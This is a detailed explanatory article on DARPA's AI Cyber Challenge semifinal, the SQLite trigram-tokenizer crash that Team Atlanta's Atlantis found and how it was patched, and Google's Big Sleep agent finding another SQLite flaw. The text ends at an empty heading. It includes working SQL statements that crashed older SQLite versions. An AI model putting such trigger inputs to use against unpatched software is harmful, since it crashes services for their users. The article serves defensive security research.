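# Team Atlanta's Atlantis and the SQLite bug it found in the 2024 AI Cyber Challenge semifinal

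## The August 2024 semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2024, during the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), an automated bug-finding system called Atlantis found a previously unknown crash in the SQLite database engine. AIxCC is a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and four other institutions, had built Atlantis for the contest. The bug was modest, but Google Project Zero (2024), Google's in-house team of bug hunters, says it inspired the team's own test of SQLite that autumn, which found a more serious flaw.

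SQLite is a database engine, the part of a program that stores data in tables and answers queries about them. Unlike most database engines, which run as separate servers, it is a small library that programmers compile into their own applications. DARPA (2025) says it is used on billions of devices, and *Critical SQLite Flaw Leaves Millions of Apps Vulnerable to Hackers* (The Hacker News, 2018) reports that Android, iOS, Windows and macOS all include it by default. A single mistake in SQLite can therefore affect a great many programs. The flaw in that headline, which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found and named Magellan, could let a remote attacker run code on a device, leak a program's memory or crash the program. How much a flaw matters depends on what an attacker can do with it, and a crash alone is relatively mild.

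### How a machine finds a bug and proves it

Much automated bug hunting relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for one that breaks it. Suppose a photo program copies each picture's caption into a space with room for 64 characters without checking the caption's length. To test the caption code, someone writes a harness, a few lines of code that take a file of arbitrary bytes and pass it to the caption function. The fuzzer then feeds file after file to the harness. When a file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, so the process gradually becomes more like a search than guessing. Eventually one file holds a caption of 65 characters. The last character is written to memory that belongs to something else, quite possibly with no visible effect, so testers compile the program with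 a sanitizer, a built-in checker that reports illegal memory accesses and similar errors as they occur.

The file with the 65-character caption is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that anyone can feed to the harness to reproduce the failure. If the photo program's maintainers did not know about the missing check when the fuzzer found it, the flaw was also a zero-day, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack.

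The AIxCC organisers accepted a bug only if it came with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers it. This rule prevents disputes over whether a bug is real, but it also limits what a system can get credit for. Team Atlanta had prepared for a contest in which language models would read code and point out suspicious places, and they list the PoV rule first among the things they misunderstood. They found it far harder to construct an input that reaches and triggers a flaw than to spot the flaw in the source. Fuzzers, by contrast, provide the triggering input for almost every bug they find.

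### The rules of the semifinal

DARPA announced AIxCC in August 2023, with $29.5 million in prizes over two years, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). *SoK*, a study of the whole contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), calls it a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which DARPA had automated systems attack and defend compiled programs written for that contest. AIxCC used the source code of real open-source software instead. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the teams credit to spend on large language models.

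Each team submitted its cyber reasoning system (CRS), the contest's name for such a program, by 15 July 2024. The semifinal was scheduled for 8 to 11 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, but the systems had evidently started running earlier. On 6 August the organisers' account on SQLite's user forum reported a bug from the competition to the developers in *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024). By then the teams could no longer intervene. Theori, the security company behind one of the systems, recalls in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that error messages were no help with nobody there to act on them, so its engineers wrote the program to return the most useful result it could and continue.

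The organisers chose five projects as targets: the Linux kernel; Jenkins, a server that automates building and testing software; the web server Nginx; SQLite; and Apache Tika, which parses files in many formats. The flaws in Jenkins and Tika were in Java code, and the rest were in C. The teams knew about Linux, Jenkins and Nginx in advance. According to Team Atlanta, the teams learned about SQLite and Tika only at the event, so no team had a particular reason to tune its system to SQLite.

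The organisers planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in copies of the projects, according to *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI’s Potential* (Diecks, 2024), written for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an adviser to the contest. Each copy began with one very large commit (a recorded change to the code) that held most of the project. Smaller commits by the organisers followed, some harmless and others introducing exactly one vulnerability each. Each project had fewer than 100 commits, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, a security company that also competed. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) put only the commits after the first in scope. To claim a find, a system had to submit the commit that introduced the flaw, the sanitizer that would catch it, and the PoV.

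A system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found and proved. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rule put systems with good repair tools but weak search tools at a disadvantage. The organisers dropped it for the final. In the semifinal, the patched program had to compile, run without crashing on the inputs that had crashed it before, and pass both public and hidden tests. The scoring server reported only whether a patch applied and compiled, not whether it worked. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the crash and passed every public test but was rejected because it failed the hidden tests.

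Each system had four hours per project and $100 to spend on language-model queries. It ran on three machines with 64 virtual processors each, without internet access, and could call only commercial models that the organisers had approved. Theori calculated that having the cheapest available model read the Linux kernel once, without analysing it, would cost around $130. A system therefore had to select which code to analyse with a model and use cheaper methods for the rest.

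DARPA combined finds and patches in this formula:

$$\text{Score} = D \times A \times \left[\alpha \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{V}{\alpha}\right) + \beta R\right]$$

Here *V* is the number of vulnerabilities a system found, *R* is the number it patched, and α and β are constants. Because of the logarithm, each additional vulnerability found added less than the one before, while every patch added the same amount. Trail of Bits estimated that patching a vulnerability was worth roughly three times as much as finding one. The multiplier *D* ranged from 1 to 2 and rewarded variety in the types of vulnerabilities. *A* started at 1 and fell with each duplicate or incorrect submission, to discourage guessing.

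### Results

DARPA (2024) announced at the close of DEF CON that the competing systems together had found 22 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java. They had also found one bug that nobody had planted, in SQLite. DARPA did not say then how many vulnerabilities had been planted. A year later, the contest's programme manager, Carney, gave the total as 59 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, so the systems found about 37% and patched about 25%, taking an average of two hours per patch. A vulnerability counts as found if any of the roughly 40 systems found it, so these percentages are an upper limit on what any single system achieved.

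The successes were also uneven. Wheeler (2024), who worked for OpenSSF and had supported DARPA on the contest, reported the results to an open-source security mailing list in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*. In a follow-up three days later, Wheeler noted that the systems had found and fixed many of the planted flaws in Nginx but only a few in most of the other projects, and had struggled with the much larger Linux kernel. Team Atlanta, who had put most of their engineering into the kernel, had the impression that no system worked properly on it. That is a little too strong, since DARPA recorded finds in all five projects and patches in all but one, presumably the kernel.

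Sources disagree about how many teams took part. Trail of Bits (2024) counted 42 on the opening day but 39 after the event. DARPA reported receiving "nearly 40" systems, and Zhang and colleagues give 42 teams. Perhaps 42 teams entered and a few never delivered a system that could run.

Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain.

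Each of the seven winning teams found more than one vulnerability, in more than one class, according to AIxCC's results dashboard. To accept the prize money, they had to agree to publish their systems as open source, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to the semifinal code of all seven. The scoreboard at DEF CON showed only which team was first to find or patch each flaw, so outsiders could not work out full scores from it. Theori says it placed first. Team Atlanta was first to find five flaws and first to patch one. It won the final a year later, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

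### Why the SQLite bug earned no points

The SQLite bug did not help Team Atlanta reach the final. In a footnote to *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team explains that previously unknown bugs did not count towards the score, and that it qualified by finding flaws the organisers had intended it to find.

In the official scoring guide, DARPA promised real flaws the same points as planted ones and made the number of confirmed real flaws the second tie-breaker between teams, but only flaws within the limit on scope counted. Some of the organisers' smaller commits reused changes from a project's actual history, and a real flaw introduced by such a change would have counted. Bugs already in the base code did not count, as Theori also reports. The SQLite bug was in the project's own public code, where AIxCC Reporting confirmed it in the version of 31 July,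 and it was most likely in the large opening commit. If so, Atlantis had no eligible commit to name for it. Submitting the bug may even have slightly lowered the team's score, because a find that scored zero reduced the accuracy multiplier.

For the final, DARPA announced that real flaws would score.

DARPA was also careful about what to call the find. Its scoring guide had used "0-day" for real flaws that nobody knew about, but in the results DARPA wrote of "one real-world bug in SQLite3". Trail of Bits and Wheeler also called it a bug. It was a zero-day by definition, since SQLite's developers had not known about it, but to many readers that word suggests a weapon, and this bug caused a crash. The label had changed somewhat by August 2025, when Carney listed the bug under "real world, non-synthetic vulnerabilities". The same slides adapt a remark by the magician Teller to suggest that a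 vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that someone has spent an unreasonable amount of time on.

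## The bug in SQLite and how it was repaired

The bug is in FTS5, SQLite's module for full-text search. Like the index at the back of a book, FTS5 keeps a list of terms and the places where each one occurs. A component called a tokenizer splits the text into these terms. Most tokenizers produce whole words, but the trigram tokenizer produces every run of three characters, so "cottage" becomes "cot", "ott", "tta", "tag" and "age". A search for "ottag" can then find "cottage", which it would miss if the index held only whole words.

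Users choose a tokenizer when they create a table, and they can add options, each a name followed by a value. With the trigram tokenizer, `case_sensitive 1` makes searches distinguish capital from small letters, and `remove_diacritics 1` makes them ignore accents. If the user gave the name of either option but left out the value, SQLite crashed. Team Atlanta gives this example:

```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
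```

### What goes wrong

A function called `fts5TriCreate` reads the options. It receives a count of words, `nArg`, and an array, `azArg`, in which each entry is a pointer, the memory address of one word. In outline, its main loop works like this:

```c
for( i=0; i<nArg; i+=2 ){              // go through the words in pairs
  zArg = azArg[i+1];                   // second word of the pair: the value
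  if( azArg[i] is "case_sensitive" )
     ...                               // check that zArg[0] is '0' or '1', store it
  else if( azArg[i] is "remove_diacritics" )
     ...                               // much the same
  else
     ...                               // unknown option: return an error
}
```

In the example, SQLite splits the text between the quotation marks into two words. The first selects the tokenizer, so `fts5TriCreate` receives only "case_sensitive", and `nArg` is 1. C numbers array entries from 0, so this option is in `azArg[0]`. On the first pass `i` is 0, which is less than `nArg`, so the loop runs and copies `azArg[1]` into `zArg`. That entry contains zero, which C treats as a null pointer. The function matches the name "case_sensitive" and tries to read `zArg[0]`, the first character of the value. This read is at address zero, where there is normally no memory,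 so the operating system stops the program.

Reading one entry too far is an off-by-one error. Such errors often read memory that belongs to something else, but this one always read an empty entry inside the array and got a null pointer. In the file that parses FTS5's options, which dates from 2014, SQLite gives the array one entry for each character in the option text, plus one more, and sets them all to zero before filling any. Each word takes up at least one character, so at least one empty entry always follows the last word. For example, the text "trigram case_sensitive" has 22 characters, so the array has 23 entries, and the two words fill only the first two.

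A sanitizer that detects reads outside allocated memory therefore reports nothing when the function reads the extra entry. The failure appears slightly later, when the function uses the null pointer. The underlying mistake is that the function never checks whether the words come in pairs, but someone reading only the crash report might conclude that it needs a test for null pointers.

### How serious it was

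To use the bug, an attacker has to get a program to run a `CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE` statement they chose. The program's copy of SQLite must also include FTS5, which SQLite builds into its core only if the programmer turns on a compile-time setting. Few programs meet the first condition. SQLite's developers write in a page on reported vulnerabilities that Chrome and Safari are the only applications they know of that deliberately let anonymous outsiders run arbitrary SQL, and that both run it in a sandbox.

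An attacker might also be able to trigger the bug by writing the incomplete option into a database file and waiting for someone to open it. A database file stores the statements that define its tables, and according to comments in SQLite's source, the same code parses the options when a program connects to an existing table. Neither Team Atlanta nor the organisers mention this kind of attack.

In either case the program crashes. The address it reads is always zero, and the function only compares what it finds there with a few permitted characters, so an attacker doesn't get the control over reads or writes that might allow more than a crash. A user who replied to AIxCC Reporting's post confirmed that the organisers' two test statements also crashed SQLite's command-line program on Windows. Google Project Zero also calls the bug a null-pointer dereference, and uses the word "exploitable" only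 for the flaw it found itself.

SQLite's developers do not regard crashes of this kind as real vulnerabilities. They argue that someone who can run arbitrary SQL can already paralyse a program with a legal query that uses up its processor time or memory. This is mostly convincing here, but it does not cover a service that lets users run SQL under strict time and memory limits. Those limits could stop a runaway query but would not prevent this crash, which could end the process for everyone using it.

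The bug seems to have no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The SQLite project keeps its own table of CVEs that concern SQLite. In the version of 4 September 2025, the only entry with a 2024 number is for a different bug, in the JSON parser, and none of the later entries fits either. The lack of a CVE is weak evidence about severity, because the developers leave it to outsiders to request CVEs. Outsiders have obtained them for very similar bugs, such as CVE-2020-13632, a null-pointer read in the search module FTS3.

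### How old it was

The trigram tokenizer began with a September 2020 post on SQLite's forum, *Trigram indexes for SQLite*, in which Willison (2020) asked for a way to speed up searches for text in the middle of words. The SQLite developer Dan Kennedy posted a working prototype the next day. It ignored its options, so a missing value could not crash it. SQLite (2020) included trigram support in its release of 1 December. By version 3.35.5, from April 2021, SQLite's code contained the faulty loop, which accepted only the `case_sensitive` option.

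The mistake entered the code between September 2020 and April 2021, most likely with the December 2020 release, so it was more than three years old by August 2024.

On 2 November 2023, SQLite (2023) added `remove_diacritics` to the trigram tokenizer. This change created a second way to trigger the bug, which was already in the loop. The tests added with it always gave the option a value.

Two other tokenizers in the same source file, ascii and unicode61, also take their options as names and values. In version 3.35.5, both start by returning an error if `nArg%2` is not zero, that is, if the number of words is odd. The trigram tokenizer needed the same check but didn't have it. Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial, and it is simple once somebody has pointed to the function.

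### Five repairs

Team Atlanta compared several patches. It used a simple prompt to ask Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o for the cause of the bug and a patch, giving them the crash logs, the statements that trigger the bug and the code of `fts5TriCreate`. It also showed a patch by Atlantis and SQLite's first official fix, and described the check that later replaced that fix. For both options, all five repairs make SQLite return an error instead of crashing. They differ in how they detect the missing value and whether the function still reads the entry after the last option.

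| Repair | How it detects a missing value | Still reads the extra entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tests for a null pointer, separately for each option | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Tests the word count and for a null pointer, once for both options | Yes |
| Atlantis | Tests the word count before reading the value | No |
| SQLite's first fix | Ends the loop early and returns an error if a word is left over | No |
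| SQLite's later check | Rejects an odd number of words at the start | No |

Claude's patch adds `!zArg` ("`zArg` is null") to the condition for each option. Team Atlanta concluded that this stops the crash without correcting the off-by-one error, and the code supports that conclusion. The remaining error has no effect when the options come from SQLite's own parser, because the array always has an extra entry set to zero. But other code can also call the function. SQLite's porter tokenizer, which reduces English words to their stems, sets up another tokenizer through FTS5's programming interface and passes options to it. An application with its own tokenizer could do the same with an array that has no extra entry, and the patched function would then read outside the array.

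GPT-4o's patch, as printed, protects both `case_sensitive` and `remove_diacritics`, although Team Atlanta says it protects only the first. The patch tests for a missing value at the start of the chain of alternatives, before the function compares the name with either option, so a missing value leads to an error whatever the name is. The patch's weakness is that this test comes one line too late, after the function has already copied `azArg[i+1]` into `zArg`. Team Atlanta may have judged a slightly different version, since the line counts in the printed patch's header do not match the lines below it.

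Both models had an easier task than a system working alone, because the team had already picked out the function for them. It is more than 255,000 lines into the combined source file that the models' patches refer to. Team Atlanta makes the same point and adds that in practice a system also has to cope with hallucinations and check that its patch is correct.

Atlantis had several language-model agents propose and refine a patch, and tested the results automatically. Its patch replaces the line that fetches the value:

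```c
const char *zArg = (i+1 < nArg) ? azArg[i+1] : NULL;
```

If there is another word, `zArg` points to it; otherwise `zArg` is null, and the next line returns an error. The function no longer reads past the last option, and the change covers both option names. This is the best of the three machine-written patches. It should accept and reject the same options from SQLite's parser as the check SQLite eventually adopted. According to Team Atlanta, the whole process took about 15 minutes, including building the program and validating the patch.

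It is unclear whether Atlantis wrote this patch during the semifinal. Team Atlanta says that Atlantis "autonomously identified and patched" the bug, which suggests that it did, but gives no date for the patch. The team also thanks a member for collecting the statistics on the patching, which sounds more like a later run that somebody was watching. The bug was probably out of scope under the contest rules, which also suggests a later run.

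Git, the version-control program, labels each version of a file with a fingerprint of its contents. The fingerprint in the Atlantis patch differs from the one in SQLite's first fix, so Atlantis was working on a different copy of the file. This might have been the contest's copy, but the team could have reused that copy afterwards. On balance, the patch seems somewhat more likely to have come from a later run than from the contest itself.

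SQLite's developers first fixed the bug differently. They changed the loop's condition from `i<nArg` to `i<nArg-1`, so that it stops before a word without a partner, and added a line after the loop that returns an error if any word remains. They made the same changes to the ascii and unicode61 tokenizers. Team Atlanta sees this as a strength of human patches, because developers remember where else in their code a similar problem might be. It also notes that the extra changes were unnecessary, since both tokenizers already rejected an odd number of words. That makes them a rather weak example of the strength it describes.

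The unnecessary changes introduced a small mistake. If SQLite ran out of memory while setting up the unicode61 tokenizer, the loop could stop early with words remaining, and the new line would then replace the out-of-memory error with a general one. The developers evidently noticed, because *fts5_tokenize.c* in version 3.46.1, the release that brought the repair to users, sets the new error only if no other error has occurred.

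According to Team Atlanta, the developers later simplified the repair by putting an even-number check at the start of `fts5TriCreate` and removing the additions to the other two tokenizers. AIxCC Reporting had proposed the same check when it first reported the bug, citing ascii and unicode61 as the model. Version 3.46.1 still has the corrected first fix, so the simpler check must have reached users in a later release.

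### A test that misses the crash

SQLite's developers added eight regression test cases for this bug to *fts5tokenizer2.test* (2023), so that they would notice if a later change brought it back. The cases appear under a comment that links to the organisers' report. Each case tries to create a table with a faulty tokenizer setting and passes only if SQLite returns an error. Two use the trigram tokenizer, with the settings `trigram none` and `trigram none 0`.

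Neither `trigram none` nor `trigram none 0` would have crashed the old code. With `trigram none`, the old function read the extra entry and got a null pointer, but it then compared "none" with the two option names it supported, found no match and returned the error that the test expects, without using the pointer. A sanitizer would not have reported anything either, because the extra entry was inside the array. With `trigram none 0`, no value is missing.

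The other six cases would also have passed before the repair. The ascii and unicode61 tokenizers already rejected both settings, and porter treats "none" as the name of another tokenizer, which it fails to find. If a developer removed the repair by accident, all eight cases would still pass. Replacing "none" with "case_sensitive" in the first trigram case would have been enough to detect the removal.

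## How Atlantis found the bug and how it was reported

None of Team Atlanta's published accounts explains which part of Atlantis produced the input that crashed SQLite. If a language model worked out the input by reading the code, the discovery is an early case of a model finding a real flaw in widely used software. If a fuzzer generated it, Atlantis did what fuzzers had been doing for years, though without human help.

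### How the rules changed Atlantis

The team's members came from Georgia Tech, its applied research arm GTRI, Samsung Research, Samsung Research America, and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Many had competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where systems that concentrated on keeping their programs running tended to beat systems that fixed bugs. These members concluded that scoring rules largely decide which kind of system wins. The AIxCC rules were still vague when the team started work in October 2023, so it guessed that the organisers would favour language models and steer teams away from fuzzing.

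Team Atlanta therefore began with static analysis, examining source code without running it. Tools such as CodeQL, which searches code for patterns, would pick out suspicious passages, and language models would filter the results. The team also fine-tuned models, training them further on code changes that had introduced or fixed bugs. Within five months it had a working system called Skynet, which did "surprisingly well" on the team's own benchmark.

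In the spring of 2024, the contest rules forced the team to drop much of this work. At the kick-off on 29 March, the organisers presented a known flaw in the Linux kernel as an example. The kernel reserved memory for an encryption key using one length supplied by the sender and then copied the key using another, without checking that the two matched. A researcher had found the flaw by searching the source with CodeQL, the kind of method the team had prepared for. But the contest also required an input that triggered the flaw, which meant setting up a particular network protocol and sending a message with carefully chosen lengths. The team therefore turned to fuzzing. DARPA also banned custom-trained and fine-tuned models from the semifinal, which ended the team's other line of work for that round.

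Other model-based parts became unnecessary as the organisers gave more details. Early harnesses came in several formats, so the team considered having models work out how to build and run each target. By June the organisers had settled on standard formats, using libFuzzer, a common fuzzing tool, for ordinary C programs and its counterpart Jazzer for Java. The team had also spent time on prompts for classifying bugs by type, but the organisers then asked for the commit that introduced the bug, which a system can find by running the crashing input on successive versions of the code.

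In August 2024 the team wrote that many of these decisions had made its model-based components unnecessary. The team said that with a baseline system running, it was time to "explore the possibility of incorporating LLMs or ML techniques".

### Fuzzer or language model?

In its post about the SQLite bug, Team Atlanta describes Atlantis quite differently, as an "LLM-based" system whose agents imitate experienced security researchers, with conventional program analysis in a supporting role. One part, which the team calls "baby-security-AGI", follows prompts based on how the team's experts audit code. Hanqing Zhao, the Georgia Tech doctoral student who wrote the post, told Georgia Tech in November 2024 that the find was "entirely autonomous". The university's article is unreliable on technical details, since it calls Atlantis itself a language model and claims that SQLite ran the contest's scoring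 algorithm. Neither Zhao's post nor the interview explains where the crashing input came from.

Both accounts could be true if they are about different parts of the system. The patching agents certainly used language models, while the August account is mostly about finding bugs.

The team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), has a section on the SQLite bug but credits the discovery only to "our automated bug-finding approach". The report describes the system that competed in the 2025 final, not its predecessor. The abstract of a conference talk, Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS* (2025), cites four zero-days as evidence that language models help to find complex vulnerabilities. The technical report also describes four, starting with the SQLite crash, so the crash is probably one of those cited in the abstract. It is poor evidence that language models help unless the team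 shows what a model contributed to finding it.

The contest's AIxCC archive links to the semifinal code, which can show which components Atlantis had. Only logs of the run, or possibly the original input, could show which one found this bug, and neither seems to be public. The SQL statements that the team and the organisers published are tidy examples, one for each option, and somebody may well have written them after studying the crash. A fuzzer's original input would probably have contained some leftover junk, whereas a model's would have looked more like ordinary SQL.

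The circumstantial evidence slightly favours the fuzzer. SQLite is an ordinary C program, so its harness was probably in the libFuzzer format, and a fuzzer could have used it straight away. Google (2024) had told competitors in June that they could easily reuse the tools of OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Google's sample system for the contest relied mainly on non-AI techniques.

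The bug's location also suggests that a fuzzer, rather than a model, found it. Only flaws in the organisers' smaller commits could score, and the SQLite post stresses that Atlantis audits a project's Git repository. A model following those commits would have been unlikely to read the trigram tokenizer, which was most likely in the large opening commit. A fuzzer tests whatever code the harness can reach, regardless of which commit added it.

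There are reasons to doubt this. A fuzzer that starts from random bytes will almost never produce a valid SQL statement containing `fts5`, `trigram` and `case_sensitive`. It needs a dictionary of keywords or some good examples to vary. Given a statement containing `trigram case_sensitive 1`, it only has to delete the final digit to trigger the bug. Such examples could have come from SQLite's own tests, but a language model could also have written them. A model could also have read all of SQLite at little cost. Theori estimated $130 for the Linux kernel, which has about 20 million lines. At that rate, SQLite's roughly 260,000 lines would cost under $2.

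Team Atlanta says that no other system discovered the bug, which is surprising if ordinary fuzzing was enough to find it. Other systems may have found it and not submitted it. A system that traced the crash to the opening commit could have determined that submitting it would earn no points and might lower its score. Team Atlanta admits that Atlantis used a simple method to trace commits in the semifinal, so it may have submitted a crash that a system with a more careful method would have discarded.

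A fuzzer probably produced the crashing input, perhaps by varying examples that a model had written. This is a guess, and a log file could disprove it.

### The division of labour in the 2025 final

The evidence about the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, is much better. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists together found 54 of 70 synthetic vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal, roughly 40 systems together had found 37% and took two hours per patch. DARPA put the average cost in the final at about $152 per task.

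Team Atlanta reported after its win that the finalists also found 18 real flaws, six in C or C++ and 12 in Java. The team credits Atlantis with three of each, but its count includes the SQLite bug from the semifinal, which DARPA counts separately. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched, and 63 planted flaws where DARPA had 70. The sources disagree on these totals, but Atlantis won easily, with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219.

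By then Atlantis had become a group of largely independent systems. For C programs it used two of them:

- Atlantis-C ran several fuzzers side by side, with language models writing some of the starting inputs.
- Atlantis-Multilang, which also handled Java, combined an ordinary fuzzer with many more model-based components.

The team kept them separate so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Hours before the deadline, it discovered a line of code that would have skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path. This mattered because the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names.

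Atlantis gave language models different amounts of freedom. Some only assisted conventional tools, for example by writing inputs for a fuzzer to vary. Others inferred details such as the format of a program's input, which the system treated as hints that might be wrong. The most independent agents explored the code themselves and tried to write inputs that would crash the program. Georgia Tech (2025) nevertheless describes the winning system as a fuzzer enhanced with language models, which is fair. In the same article, the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, recalls that its members began the contest as "AI skeptics". They seem to have bet on language models early partly because they thought the organisers wanted teams to use them.

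Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis-Multilang with 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed verification and attribute this to its "multi-tier LLM integration". Their appendix gives rather weak support for that explanation, at least in C. Of the 35 C harnesses it lists on which Atlantis produced a verified PoV, Multilang's ordinary fuzzer succeeded on 25 and was the only module to succeed on 21. The modules built around language models succeeded on seven. However, the modules shared inputs, so the fuzzer may have reached some crashes by varying an input that a model had generated. The logs are also incomplete.

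Zhang and colleagues measured more directly what fuzzing can do alone. They ran the same ordinary fuzzer three times on each harness known to contain a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run. Across the three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

Six of the seven finalists each found between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 22 distinct flaws in total. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage, partly because three of the systems were little more than basic fuzzing with models added. Models did well when the organisers supplied a recent code change to examine, as was the case for 15 of the 22 flaws. Models also helped when an input had to follow a complex grammar or pass a difficult check, such as a regular expression.

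The experiment somewhat overstates the fuzzer's ability, because the researchers ran it under laboratory conditions on harnesses they knew were worthwhile. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find by fuzzing, because they wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates. Several of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which helped pay for the study, but they had no obvious interest in showing that a plain fuzzer could find half the flaws.

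The SQLite crash has something in common with both groups. It is a simple memory error in C, which fuzzers are good at finding, but reaching it requires input that follows SQL's grammar, which models handle well. It is plausible that a model and a fuzzer found it together, with the model writing SQL and the fuzzer mutating it.

Team Atlanta has since pledged $2 million, half of its prize from the final, to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep running Atlantis on open-source projects. *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that a version adapted for use outside the contest found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity.

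### From the contest to SQLite's users

The organisers, not Team Atlanta, reported the SQLite bug, and they did so in public.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 21:33 | AIxCC Reporting describes the crash on SQLite's public forum |
| 6 August, 22:49 UTC | SQLite's developers commit the first fix |
| 8 August | A forum user confirms that both test statements now return an error; DEF CON opens |
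| 11 August | DARPA announces the find with the semifinal results |
| 14 August | A forum user notes that version 3.46.1 is out with the fix |
| 16 August | Wheeler tells the oss-security mailing list |

If the forum also uses UTC, the fix took about 76 minutes. The forum cannot be using US local time, because the post would then be later than the fix, and the fix's commit message links to the post. The user who announced the release was Simon Willison, whose question in 2020 had led to the trigram tokenizer.

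The report came two days before DEF CON opened. Since the organisers had confirmed the crash in SQLite's code as of 31 July, they may have known about it for several days before they posted. The event in Las Vegas was at least partly a presentation of work the machines had already done.

The public report suggests that the organisers did not think the bug was dangerous. They published two working ways to trigger it before any fix existed, and for about a week users of released versions had no official release to upgrade to. People who find a serious flaw usually tell the developers privately first. After the AIxCC final, according to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers and their partners contacted each project privately and withheld details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

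But the organisers may just have followed SQLite's custom. Wheeler says the bug went through the project's "usual process", and SQLite's developers do not regard such crashes as vulnerabilities. In their commit message and release notes, they mention only "improved robustness" in reading tokenizer options. The speed of the repair is weak evidence of how severe the bug was, because the developers only had to add a small check, and the organisers had suggested one in their post.

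The mailing list Wheeler wrote to is for open-source security news, but the message summarized the contest's results and mentioned the bug in one short paragraph. It did not describe the flaw, name the affected versions or advise anyone to upgrade. A year later, Kim and colleagues called the bug "a genuine security issue", but nobody involved in reporting it in August 2024 seems to have treated it as urgent.

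## Google's Big Sleep find and how the two compare

Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities. It uses a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to try next. Its predecessor, Naptime, had a code browser, a debugger, a sandbox for Python scripts and a reporting tool, according to SC Media's *Google's Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite*. The Big Sleep team had been measuring its progress on small programs with known flaws. In autumn 2024, it ran its first extensive test on real software, choosing SQLite because of Team Atlanta's find.

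### An experiment with recent commits

The Big Sleep team had its agent use variant analysis, which starts from a known fix or code change and looks for similar flaws that remain. Attackers also work this way, and Google Project Zero takes their continued success with variants of patched flaws as a sign that fuzzing misses these variants. The team also thought the language models of the time would do better with a definite starting point than with an open-ended search.

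The researchers collected recent commits to SQLite and manually removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. They gave the agent a commit's message and changed lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain. In the published run, the agent started from a change to query planning, which it took to be a fix for slow or wrong queries. SC Media says instead that the agent started from an earlier SQLite vulnerability.

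Google's account does not give the number of commits, the number of failed runs or the cost, so the agent's success rate is unknown.

### From a commit to a crash

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its seed commit was a fairly large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table in SQL, but program code produces its contents. FTS5 tables, where Atlantis found its bug, are also virtual tables.

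The agent summarised the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle conditions in a query's `WHERE` clause, which determines the rows a query returns. It identified two functions in the query planner as possible sources of the problem. After reading the code around them, it ran a modified version of the test that came with the commit. The attempt failed because the test needed an extension called tcl, which the researchers' build of SQLite did not include.

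The agent recognised the problem and searched the source for virtual tables it could use instead. It found several in SQLite's command-line program and picked `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. It still described its goal only vaguely, as triggering "incorrect constraint handling". The program then crashed in `seriesBestIndex`, which was not one of the two suspected functions.

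Only after the crash did the agent work out the cause. It traced the failure to a column number outside the expected range and wrote a short query to trigger it:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

Big Sleep made a small mistake in its reasoning when it concluded that any column number below 1 would trigger the bug, because the function handles column 0 separately. It identified the correct case in its final report, which Google calls almost ready to send to the developers.

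The process was looser than the term "variant analysis" suggests. Google says the flaw was only loosely related to the seed commit, which it considers common when humans do this work too. The commit mainly pointed the agent towards virtual tables and their conditions, and the flaw happened to be nearby.

Compiling SQLite with debug assertions also helped the researchers. These checks stop the program when something the programmer relied on is false. SQLite's developers had already written an assertion for this mistake. When the agent's query triggered it, the program stopped and printed the function, the line and the failed condition.

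### Writing before the start of an array

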